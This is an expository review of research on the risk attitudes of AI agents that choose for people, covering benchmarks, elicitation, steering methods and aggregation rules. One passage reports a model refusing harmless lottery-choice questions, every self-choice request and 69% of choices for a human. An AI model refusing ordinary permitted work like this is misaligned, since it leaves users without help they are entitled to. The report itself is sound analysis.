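With this spread, a sensible chooser's premium cannot exceed 50%. At the top of the range, Sonnet was indifferent between about $7.6 million for certain and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Many people would find that reasonable, since the first few million dollars change a life more than the next few million. Llama and Qwen stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every level.

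The prompt stated the expected value, so difficulty calculating it cannot explain the models' caution at high stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the caution comes either from human patterns in the training text or from training that teaches care when consequences are large. In practice, a client who tries an agent out with $1,000 may find it more cautious when she hands over her life savings. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral in a small token game but did not maximise expected value everywhere.

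### Changes that should not matter

If a model has a steady attitude to risk, rewording the question should not change its choices. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four models with dozens of rewrites of the token game and about thirty added sentences. Some sentences mentioned an audience, such as a financial adviser who would review the answer or a poker group that would see it. Others claimed that most people choose the certain amount, or that the tokens mattered a great deal. Irrelevant sentences, such as one saying it was Tuesday, served as controls.

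In the paper's stability table, where larger numbers mean more variation, Claude Opus 5 is less stable than the other models, although the text describes it as more stable. Its certainty equivalent varied over a range of 0.91 tokens across the added sentences, compared with 0.001 or less for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Reversing the order of the options changed Opus's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together rather than separately changed it by 1.46. The last change is larger than the 1.12-token difference between its choices for itself and for a human, and the other two are not much smaller. The order of options cannot explain that difference, because the beneficiary test used both orders equally often, but a different layout might well have produced different certainty equivalents.

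The figures for added sentences are weak evidence of how an announced review affects a model, because they pool all the sentences and leave out the fifth of results that varied most. If the sentence about the adviser's review had a strong effect on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other sentences had none, the table would still show a zero.

Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, out of their main analysis because it often refused to answer. It refused every request to choose for itself with plain tokens and 69% of requests to choose for a human. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, and they depended heavily on wording. In a case about an AI system's freedom to act without review, the model refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first.

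### Teachers' pensions and other realistic cases

Mikaelson and colleagues replaced the tokens with practical decisions in thirteen short scenarios. Six concerned people: a medical treatment, a pension fund, a drought-resistant crop, a subway extension, a school curriculum and a wildlife programme. The other seven concerned an AI system's own resources or standing. Each scenario offered a choice between a sure result and an even chance of a better or worse one. The researchers varied the sure result to find the point at which a model switched from one option to the other.

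Most models stayed close to risk neutral in most scenarios, even when the outcome affected patients or schoolchildren. The main exception was a pension scenario, in which the model managed public school teachers' retirement savings and chose between a fund with a steady return and one that would earn either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse here, though they had been nearly risk neutral elsewhere.

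The models were somewhat more cautious than they appear from the annual percentages. Ten years at 12% multiplies the fund by 3.11, and ten years at 2% multiplies it by 1.22. The average is 2.16, equivalent to a steady return of about 8.0%. A manager who was risk-neutral about the final sum would therefore prefer the gamble even to a sure 7%.

Training text about prudent investing seems a likelier cause of the caution about the pension gamble than the gamble's structure, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest it too. Another possible cause is that every teacher shares one outcome. In the medical scenario, half the patients do well on the risky treatment and half do badly, so the average result for a large group is almost certain. But a whole district also shares one outcome from the new curriculum, and that did not make GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini cautious.

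Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, most of all in those about an AI system's autonomy and influence. In one reply to the pension scenario, it calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return but chose the safe fund, arguing that the teachers had not consented to the bet and could not easily replan their retirements. In another, it chose the gamble over a guaranteed 5% return, saying that the extra return justified the risk and that a pension fund was suited to bearing it. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Still, the replies show that Opus can cite a principal's circumstances to justify either option.

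### Expected value as a procedure

OpenAI's full-size models moved toward risk neutrality in the token game over successive generations. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The models also became less sensitive to wording. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes occurred because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. That calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, while a judgement about what would be wise may change with the wording.

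To test this, they compared seven newer models with older ones from the same families. The scenario shifted the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable cases and the newer models' in 43 of 141. The older models had given the story more weight than the expected value, rather than simply getting the arithmetic wrong. When they chose the option with the lower expected value, most of them still stated an expected value in at least 93% of their replies, and the figure was rarely wrong.

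Newer models more often explain their choices without engaging with the scenario. Two other language models classified the explanations and were not told which model had written each reply. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that did not engage with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This fits Ge and colleagues' finding that mathematical training separates the two groups of models, although the benchmark does not test what caused the change.

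Models can also be stable without maximising expected value. When a scenario attached an explicit consequence to the bad outcome, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized, models were risk-averse, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their choices. Cautious models were much less stable when the bad outcome was only a smaller quantity of something, such as revenue or trips. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation points to one clear rule, whether to maximise the average or never to cross a threshold.

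A stable rule helps a principal only if it suits her. A model that always maximises expected value would take the gamble on 100 or nothing for Kate, even though she would rather have the sure 40. It would do so every time, however she phrased the request, unless she told it about her attitude to risk and it acted on that.

### An older model in the stag hunt

DeAngelo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini took more risk when choosing for a pair than for itself. They had copies of the model play the stag hunt against each other for 15 rounds, in which Hare always pays 8 and Stag pays 9 or 1 depending on the other player's choice. The model chose Stag, the risky option, 61% of the time for itself and 76% of the time for a pair, though its partner was only described in the prompt. Charness and Jackson's human players also chose Stag 61% of the time for themselves, but they became more cautious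 when choosing for a pair.

Small changes to the experiment had large effects:

| Version of the game | Stag, for itself | Stag, for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 76% |
| Options named A and B instead of Stag and Hare | 1% | 3% |
| "You are a man" | 79% | 56% |
| "You are a woman" | 63% | 18% |
| 75-year-old persona | 74% | 43% |
| Introverted persona | 13% | 4% |
| Extroverted persona | 100% | 88% |
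| Competitive persona | 18% | 89% |
| Opponent plays Stag half the time, at random | 36% | 38% |
| Opponent plays Stag 7/8 of the time, at random | 74% | 88% |

The model almost stopped choosing Stag when the names were hidden, even though the payoffs were the same. Its original choices must have depended heavily on the wording, perhaps because the game is famous and appeared in GPT-4o-mini's training data. When choosing for a pair, the model became more cautious with either gender persona and with the older, introverted and extroverted personas, but far bolder with the competitive one. The difference between its choices for itself and for others is therefore not fixed in this game, and a single sentence in the prompt can reverse it.

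The study's statistics also overstate the evidence. Each version of the original game produced 15,000 decisions, but these came from 500 sessions of 30 decisions each. Once both copies had chosen the same option, they kept choosing it, so most decisions in a session repeated the first few. DeAngelo and colleagues treat the decisions as independent and report a chi-squared statistic of 772 for the difference between 61% and 76%. If each session counted as a single observation, the statistic would be about 26, still far above the 3.8 needed for conventional significance. With the names hidden, the statistic would fall from 44 to about 1.5, so the difference between 1% and 3% could easily be chance. Fewer than five sessions in which both copies kept choosing Stag could produce the 3%.

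Locking in also makes it doubtful that the extra Stag choices added risk. The published counts imply that a copy that chose Stag met another Stag 97% of the time when playing for itself and 99% when playing for a pair. Both rates are above the break-even point of 87.5%, so Stag was the better choice in both versions. The pairs of copies may have coordinated better rather than become more willing to gamble.

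The random opponents help separate these possibilities. Against an opponent that plays Stag 7/8 of the time, Stag and Hare have the same expected value, and coordination cannot improve the odds. GPT-4o-mini still chose Stag more often for a pair (88%) than for itself (74%), which is the best evidence in the study that it took more risk for someone else. But against an opponent that plays Stag half the time, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Stag earns only 5 points on average against this opponent, yet the model chose it in more than a third of rounds, so it was not reliably responding to the odds either.

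### Why the results point in opposite directions

In the token game, Mikaelson and colleagues state the odds exactly and ask the model to estimate what a human would prefer, so a cautious choice may be only a prediction about people. In the stag hunt, DeAngelo and colleagues ask the model to choose a move, but the prompt does not give the chance that the other side will play Stag. The model has to estimate it from the opponent's past moves and its own assumptions about players in such a game. If the mention of a pair raises this estimate, the model will choose Stag more often even if its attitude to risk has not changed.

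The beneficiaries also differ, since only the human receives the tokens in the token game, while the model and its partner receive the same payoff in the stag hunt. GPT-4o-mini is also much older than the nine models in the benchmark, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models were generally more sensitive to the story around a gamble.

A direct test of responsibility would keep the odds and the model the same and change only the instruction. In one version, the model would predict what the person would choose, and in the other it would choose what it thought best for her. If it took the sure amount equally often in both, prediction alone could explain its caution. The prediction in the token game must be crude because the model knows only that the person is human, so it would make the same choice for Kate and Nate.

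## Whose attitude to risk an agent should act on

One way to serve both Kate and Nate is to give each of them an agent that chooses as its principal would. Clatterbuck and colleagues call this a *proxy agent* and compare it with a press representative or the executor of an estate, who acts in someone else's place. The case for proxy agents has three premises:

1. The principal has a definite attitude to risk.
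2. The agent can learn what that attitude is.
3. The agent should act on it.

Experiments can test the first two premises, while the third is a moral question.

### One attitude or several

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* separates two sources of caution: decreasing marginal utility, and giving less weight to the chance of winning. For a lottery with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, the value is

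u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)]

The function u gives the utility of each payoff, and r turns the chance p of the better payoff into a weight. The chooser starts with the utility of the worse payoff and adds the possible improvement in utility multiplied by its weight. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the improvement has a weight of only 0.25.

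Someone with this squared weight who values every unit of money equally would value the gamble on 100 or nothing at 25, the same as someone with square-root utility. The two would agree on every price list made up of gambles that pay H with probability p and otherwise nothing, whatever the prizes and the odds. The chooser with the squared weight has a certainty equivalent of p² × H. The chooser with square-root utility has an expected utility of p√H, and squaring that gives the same certainty equivalent.

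The two choosers disagree once the worse payoff rises. If both payoffs rise by 100, the gamble pays 200 or 100. The chooser with the squared weight values it at 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 125. For the chooser with square-root utility, the expected utility is (14.14 + 10) / 2 = 12.07, and the certainty equivalent is about 146. Offered a sure 135 instead, the first would take it and the second would gamble.

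Some common preferences fit no utility function. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the opposite.

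Risk-weighted expected utility allows both preferences. With three outcomes, the formula adds a weighted step for each improvement from one outcome to the next. With the squared weight and square-root utility, the certain $1 million is worth 1,000 and the alternative lottery about 992. The 10% chance of $5 million is worth 22, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 12.

Even so, Buchak's theory is not a safe basis for an agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that experiments comparing theories of risky choice have produced conflicting results, and that different theories fit different people even within one task. A single person may also follow different rules in different settings. Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain with one utility function.

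There is better evidence that people have a rough general tendency to seek or avoid risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which Dohmen and colleagues found that asking people how willing they are to take risks gives a fairly reliable estimate of their willingness. One underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes. An agent could learn from the answers that Kate is more cautious than Nate, but not whether she would take a sure 40 over the gamble.

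People's attitudes to risk also depend on how many choices they consider together. Many would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, yet accept a hundred such tosses. The average gain is $125 a toss, and the chance of losing money over a hundred tosses is only about 7%. (Clatterbuck and colleagues give the average as $250, which does not match the payoffs.) If the tosses are offered one at a time, an agent that defers to its principal's view of each toss will refuse them all, and she will miss a series she would have accepted.

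Retirement savings raise the same difficulty. Someone who picks the safe investment every year will probably retire with much less, which may be the outcome she most wanted to avoid. In the abstract for the Global Priorities Institute seminar *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma notes that people tend to treat small and large stakes inconsistently. This is irrational under expected utility theory, but the theory does not determine which of the two attitudes should change. An agent that defers to its principal therefore still has to decide which of her attitudes to follow.

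### What an agent can learn from choices and instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested two ways of telling an agent about one's attitude to risk. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems, with their earlier choices still in view. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these to score the agents. Any of the agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, so participants had a financial reason to write useful instructions.

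After excluding people whose instructions were uninformative or pasted in, Ellis and Huang had 267 participants. For each of them they set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5. One agent saw the person's 13 earlier choices, and the other saw the instructions. They also ran several comparisons:

| Information about the person | Share of the 13 new choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
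| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of an AI | 75% |

Past choices were more informative than instructions, but the difference was small compared with the share of choices that neither agent could predict. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, and seeing 13 of the person's past choices added only 9 percentage points. Two of the 13 new questions were easy because nearly everyone prefers the same lottery. The agent that saw past choices predicted 99% of the answers to these correctly, but only about 70% of the answers to the rest. Some errors may be unavoidable, since a person who is nearly indifferent between two lotteries might choose differently on another day.

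Two choices were enough for the agent to do as well as it did with the written instructions, provided the choices came from questions on which people disagree. These questions were either hard comparisons between similar lotteries or designed to reveal preferences like those in Allais's problem. A short calibration could therefore be practical, though more choices of either type helped a little.

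People's instructions seem to have been less useful mainly because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, while the instructions Claude wrote from the same people's choices averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices themselves. People used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude, which used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as they did. Written instructions can evidently convey the information an agent needs, but most people do not know which words to use.

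The gap in accuracy between the two agents was widest for people whose preferences are hardest to summarise. Ellis and Huang counted how often each participant's first 13 choices violated expected utility theory in one of four ways. With each violation, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent that relied on instructions and by 2.6 for the agent that relied on choices. Three quarters of the participants had at least one violation, and among the rest the two agents did about equally well. If people lack a definite attitude to risk, an agent may therefore be unable to learn it.

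Results also varied widely between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. When participants had to choose between the two agents, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 63%, so people may have slight insight into which agent is better. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from wrong beliefs about the agents rather than from not caring about accuracy.

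Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and found similar results, except when a principal's choices and instructions favored different lotteries. In these conflicts, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The choice of model therefore partly determines whether an agent does what its principal asked for or what she usually does. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish both from her *deep preferences*, which would best satisfy her underlying values and which they consider the hardest to elicit.

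The two sets of lotteries in the experiment were very similar, and some of the new pairs only multiplied the old stakes by ten. The results therefore do not show that an agent could use lottery choices to decide how early someone should leave for the airport. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that it could, because choices between hypothetical lotteries predict actual behaviour poorly. They prefer records of real behaviour and self-reports about a person's general willingness to take risks, which an agent can refine over time.

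A travel agent could learn about a user's attitude to risk by offering her two itineraries with the same average travel time, 15.2 hours. One has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, while the other has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Her choice is direct evidence of her attitude to the kind of risk the agent will have to handle. After a bad result, the agent could also check its estimate by telling her that the outcome had, say, a 20% chance and asking whether she still wants decisions like that one.

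### Setting a model to a chosen attitude

Knowing Kate's attitude to risk helps only if the model can act on it. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried to change the risk attitudes of six small open models and found that changing the wording of the prompt was enough to shift them substantially. On a 13-question scale of financial risk tolerance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one. But an instruction to be cautious doesn't specify how cautious the model should be.

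Wang and colleagues then used utility functions to generate exact target choices between lotteries, following cautious, risk-seeking and more complicated patterns, and tested whether the models could reproduce them. Putting up to 40 sample choices in the prompt did not help, but further training did. The more successful training method, *direct preference optimisation*, trains a model to favour the target answer over the alternative. Afterwards, the models gave the target answer for 85% to 98% of new lottery pairs, depending on the model and the target.

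Sample choices failed here, whereas two were enough to improve predictions in Ellis and Huang's study. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model, so small models may be unable to use the method. The training also had a narrow effect. On a questionnaire about several areas of life, the retrained models differed clearly in financial risk-taking but much less in health, recreation, ethics and social matters. An agent trained on a client's investment choices might still treat her medical risks as it did before.

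Another method changes the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they replaced the rejected gamble with a random new one, and they inferred the model's preferences from the gambles it kept choosing. They identified the pattern of internal activity that best predicted those preferences. Adding this pattern, called a *steering vector*, made the model more willing to take gambles such as an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000, and subtracting it made the model less willing.

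A vector that Zhu and colleagues built from contrasting words for risk and safety had little effect on the same choices. The model's choices were a better guide to what drives its behaviour, just as people's choices were more informative than their instructions. The method can make an agent more or less cautious. Giving an agent Kate's certainty equivalent of 35 would be a further step, and it would first require a good estimate of that number.

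### Proxies and tools

Even when an agent has a good estimate of its principal's attitude to risk, whether it should act on that estimate may depend on why risk matters to the principal. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious investor whose adviser secretly bets her retirement savings on something that could have lost them all. The bet pays off, and she ends up slightly richer than she would have been with a safe investment. If she is cautious only as a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also cares about not having her savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed her even though the bet paid off.

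Clatterbuck and colleagues connect these two views of risk to two kinds of agent. If risk matters to people in itself, an agent should be a proxy and defer to its principal's attitude. If attitudes to risk are only strategies, an agent can be an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose developers choose an attitude that tends to produce good results. The choice also depends on the agent's role. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in Kate's name represents her, and would do so badly if it took risks she never takes. People do not expect a doctor or a travel agent to represent them in this way.

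Tools can still leave people some choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to the investment options that financial firms offer ordinary savers, such as these from the broker Charles Schwab:

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Hypothetical value in 2014 of $10,000 invested in 1970 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

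A saver can see what each level of risk has meant in practice without describing her own attitude. Experts have also left out the extremes, so no portfolio is all stocks or all bonds. Developers could publish similar records for AI travel agents, showing how many flights each version's users missed and how long they waited in airports. This would be harder for proxies, because a proxy set up for one person has no long record of its own.

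People still need self-knowledge to choose from a menu of portfolios. Ellis and Huang's participants could not reliably pick the better of two agents, and a saver might also pick the wrong portfolio. The participants had no track records to go by, though, and might choose better with them.

The proxy view is hard to defend when the principal is reckless. Someone who likes to drive 30 mph over the speed limit should not get a self-driving car that does the same. A principal's caution about one outcome can also endanger other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who is extremely averse to being late, so her car speeds to give her the best chance of arriving on time.

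One reply is to limit deference, so that the agent matches any attitude to risk within a reasonable range and none outside it. This handles the speeding driver, because almost everyone agrees that the other people on the road have a claim not to bear such a risk. The limit is harder to justify when only the principal stands to lose. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a developer may offer an assistant that puts a client's entire savings into lottery tickets. Refusing would protect her from a near-certain loss but override a choice about her own money, and they treat such paternalism as controversial.

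### When the agent does not know

An agent will often have to choose before it has learned anything about its principal. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak argues that anyone choosing for another person should assume that person has the most risk-avoiding attitude that is reasonable, unless they know otherwise. Buchak's example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts do not work. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive them without seatbelts, but doesn't need permission to stop and fix the belts, even if this makes everyone late and they would all have preferred to go without.

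In the running example, suppose that reasonable certainty equivalents range from 25 to 50. Buchak's principle requires the agent to assume 25 for a new client and take any larger sure amount. If the sure amount is 30 and the client is Nate, who values the gamble at 45, he gets an option worth 15 less to him than the gamble. A risk-neutral agent would make the opposite mistake by turning down a sure 40 for a client who values the gamble at only 25, which also leaves her with an option worth 15 less to her. Defending Buchak's principle requires a reason to think that the risk-neutral agent's mistake is worse.

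Buchak appeals to common moral judgement here. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a missed gain is a loss of the same kind of value, and that a client can rightly complain about an overcautious financial planner. They add that counting losses more heavily than missed gains is itself a strong form of risk aversion, so the argument for caution is partly circular.

A defender of Buchak could reply that the seatbelt case is about consent rather than the size of the loss, because exposing someone to danger requires her consent in a way that delaying her does not. This fits the legal duty of care, which usually treats harm as injury or loss. The reply is more convincing for physical danger than for money, because someone who hires an agent to invest has already agreed to some risk.

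Experimental data also support caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that between 56% and 81% of participants in Holt and Laury's experiments were risk-averse, while at most 15% were risk-seeking. A mildly cautious default would therefore suit more people than a risk-neutral one. This is a reason to use the typical attitude rather than the most cautious reasonable one, so it supports something closer to the mild extra caution that some models show when choosing for a human.

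Buchak's principle applies only until the agent knows the person's attitude, and it is unclear how much evidence that takes. Ellis and Huang's agents still got about three in ten of the less obvious questions wrong after seeing 13 choices. If 13 choices are enough, an agent could start taking risks for someone after a few minutes of questions, but if they are not, the cautious default would apply to nearly everyone for a long time.

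### A coin toss for each person, almost no risk for the designer

A company that builds an agent for many users determines thousands of choices at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that it is often unclear whom such an agent acts for. It could be the individual user, the person whose job the agent has taken over, or someone who controls many agents, such as a designer or a regulator. She calls this the *moral proxy problem* and argues that the answer affects how much risk an agent should take.

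Suppose 1,000 people each have a choice between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing, with a separate draw for each person. If the agent gambles for everyone, the total averages 50,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is 50 for one draw. For independent draws it grows with the square root of their number, so for the total it is 50 × √1,000, or about 1,580. The designer can be confident of a total between about 47,000 and 53,000. The sure option gives 40,000, and the chance that gambling gives less is about one in ten billion. But each person has a 50% chance of getting nothing, and about 500 of them will.

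In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. She expects many people to choose the certain rescue, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But if a designer sets one policy for a hundred such emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average. The chance that the risky policy saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma concludes that a designer who controls enough independent choices should make the agent risk-neutral in each of them, while an agent that acts for an individual may need to be risk-averse.

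The argument seems stronger for the rescue centre than for the 1,000 gamblers. Someone who knows that she will be one of the four people in danger, but not which one, has a 1 in 4 chance of survival if the centre always goes to the single victim. If it always goes to the three, her chance is 3/4 × 1/2, or 3 in 8, so she should prefer the risky policy however cautious she is. Kate has no such reason to accept the gamble on 100 or nothing, because the higher total goes to other people and she would rather have her 40.

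Pooling the winnings would give her a reason, since each person would then receive close to 50. An insurer or a pension fund can do this, but an agent that books flights or invests separately for each client usually cannot.

The calculation also depends on the draws being independent. If one coin toss decided every outcome, the designer would face the same gamble as everyone else. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of draws would raise the standard deviation tenfold, to about 15,900. Investments tend to fall together in a crash, and copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time. A designer who relied on the average in such cases could be taking a large risk with everyone's money.

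Thoma finds serious problems with both approaches. If agents follow their users' caution, designers must knowingly choose a policy that will almost certainly produce a worse total outcome. If agents follow the designer's view, companies or governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make, even though reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take. She suggests that adjustable risk settings would respect this disagreement, but cautious users' settings would still lower the total.

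Users sometimes have their own reasons to prefer a common policy. As Thoma explains in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a designer can look for the driving style that is safest when self-driving cars interact, while an individual owner has to treat the other cars' behaviour as fixed. Every owner might therefore accept a shared setting. But this argument does not apply to the rescue centre or the 1,000 gamblers, because one agent's choice there does not affect anyone else's odds.

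Thoma argues that an agent cannot always act for both the user and the designer, with the two sharing responsibility, because their perspectives can require different designs and an agent can have only one. If a risk-neutral rescue agent fails to save anyone when it could have saved one person for certain, it seems unfair to blame a user who would have chosen the certain rescue. Blaming the designer seems equally unfair if many cautious agents cause extra deaths because the designer was required to follow their users' wishes. Thoma also observes that AI designers usually aim to maximise the expected value of some objective, which already amounts to taking the designer's perspective. Developers may have adopted this perspective without deciding whom their agents act for.

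## Combining several people's attitudes to one risk

Suppose an agent acts for its users rather than its designer, and the users disagree about taking a risk whose outcome they will all share. Even a perfect estimate of each user's attitude to risk would not be enough for the agent to decide. It also needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one choice.

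### Four rules and two groups

Suppose an agent can gamble on a single coin toss on behalf of three people. If it gambles, all three get 100 or all three get nothing. If it does not, each gets 40. The table shows the results of applying four simple rules to two groups, with each person's certainty equivalent for the gamble in brackets.

| Rule | Gamble if... | Ana (44), Ben (42), Cara (15) | Dev (38), Eli (36), Fay (49) |
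|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | more than half prefer it | Gamble (2 to 1) | Sure 40 (2 to 1) |
| Average | the average certainty equivalent is above 40 | Sure 40 (33.7) | Gamble (41) |
| Worst-off person | the lowest certainty equivalent is above 40 | Sure 40 (15) | Sure 40 (36) |
| Expected value | its expected value is above 40 | Gamble (50) | Gamble (50) |

Each of the four rules gives a different pair of answers, so an experimenter can distinguish them by testing an agent on both groups. With only one group, each rule would give the same answer as one other rule. However, an agent that always takes the sure amount gives the same answers as the worst-off rule, and one that always gambles gives the same answers as the expected-value rule. Two more choices would distinguish these agents from ones that follow the rules. If all three certainty equivalents are above 40, the worst-off rule requires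 the gamble, and if the sure amount rises to 60, the expected-value rule requires taking it.

The majority and average rules disagree because only the average depends on how much each person stands to lose. The sure 40 is worth 4 less to Ana and 2 less to Ben than the gamble, while the gamble is worth 25 less to Cara than the sure 40. Under the average rule, the agent takes the sure 40 because Cara's 25 is more than Ana and Ben's combined 6. Under the majority rule, it gambles because two of the three people prefer the gamble.

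Averaging certainty equivalents assumes that a unit of money matters equally to everyone, but people differ in what money is worth to them. In the other group, Fay's loss of 9 from the sure amount outweighs Dev's and Eli's combined loss of 6 from the gamble. If Fay is rich and the other two are behind on their rent, their loss probably matters more than hers. In this choice, the worst-off rule doesn't require comparing what money is worth to each person, because it effectively gives everyone a veto over the gamble.

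The average rule is also the only one of the four under which someone can gain by lying. Eli prefers the sure 40, and he can get it by claiming a certainty equivalent of 30, which lowers the group's average to 39. In a majority vote between two options, a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Majority voting loses this protection when there are more options. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which any voting rule that picks one winner from people's rankings must let one voter decide, allow only two possible outcomes, or sometimes let a voter gain by voting insincerely.

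### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi took a different approach in 1955. Instead of proposing a rule, he asked what form any rule must have if it meets a few demands. His theorem has four premises:

1. Each principal maximises expected utility.
2. The agent does too.
3. If every principal considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the agent. Economists call this the *Pareto principle*.
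4. Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

It follows, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + ... + wₙUₙ(x)

If each principal gets the same expected utility from two lotteries, the Pareto principle makes the agent indifferent between them. The agent's valuation of a lottery can therefore depend only on the list of the principals' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages their lists and, because the agent maximises expected utility, must also average the agent's valuations of them. The agent's valuation must therefore be a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, perhaps with a constant added.

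The expected-value rule fails the third premise. If the certainty equivalents were 36, 38 and 39, everyone would prefer the sure 40, but the rule would still require the gamble. The average rule fails the second premise. If one person is risk-neutral and another has square-root utility, their certainty equivalents for the gamble are 50 and 25. The average is 37.5, so the rule ranks the gamble equal to a sure 37.5. If each option paid out only when a second coin landed heads, someone who maximises expected utility would remain indifferent, but the average rule would rank the gamble higher, because its average certainty equivalent would be 15.6 and the other option's would be 14.1.

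A weighted sum uses utilities instead. If each person's utility is a power of the payoff, scaled so that nothing is worth 0 and 100 is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 to everyone. The sure 40 is worth about 0.46 to Ana, 0.48 to Ben and 0.72 to Cara. With equal weights, the sure 40 beats the gamble by 1.66 to 1.5 for these three, but loses by 1.47 to 1.5 for Dev, Eli and Fay. The average rule makes the same choices.

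The result depends on the scale of each person's utilities, however. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that multiplying a person's utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves her preferences over lotteries unchanged. If the agent divides Cara's utilities by five, she makes the same choices as before, but the gamble now wins by 1.10 to 1.09. Harsanyi's theorem provides no basis for preferring one scale to the other.

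Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with the same chance of becoming each member of the group, with that person's preferences. If the observer maximises expected utility, she will rank options by the group's average utility. But she has to compare being Ana with 40 to being Cara with 40, and it is unclear that anyone can do this after setting aside her own preferences. Mongin and Pivato also report Pattanaik's objection that the observer needs her own attitude to risk to judge the lottery over identities, and that different attitudes lead to different rules.

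Another objection is that someone acting for society arguably ought to be more careful than someone managing her own affairs. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) notes that one of Harsanyi's axioms instead gives the social chooser the same attitude to risk as the individuals. If Ana, Ben and Cara all had a certainty equivalent of 42, the Pareto principle would require the agent to gamble, even if it strongly believed it should be careful with money in its care. The objection is weaker when the principals are the only people affected, because a more cautious agent would then be overruling their unanimous decision about their own money.

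No real agent will satisfy the premises exactly. But according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), if an agent maximises expected utility and violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its rule will still be close to a weighted sum.

### Choosing a common scale

One way to fix the weights is *relative utilitarianism*. It gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1, then adds the utilities up. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, arrive at it by way of an impossibility. They ask for a rule with five properties:

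- The agent maximises expected utility.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It ignores who holds which preferences.
- Its ranking of the options on the menu depends only on people's preferences among those options.
- Taking an option off the menu does not change its ranking of the rest.

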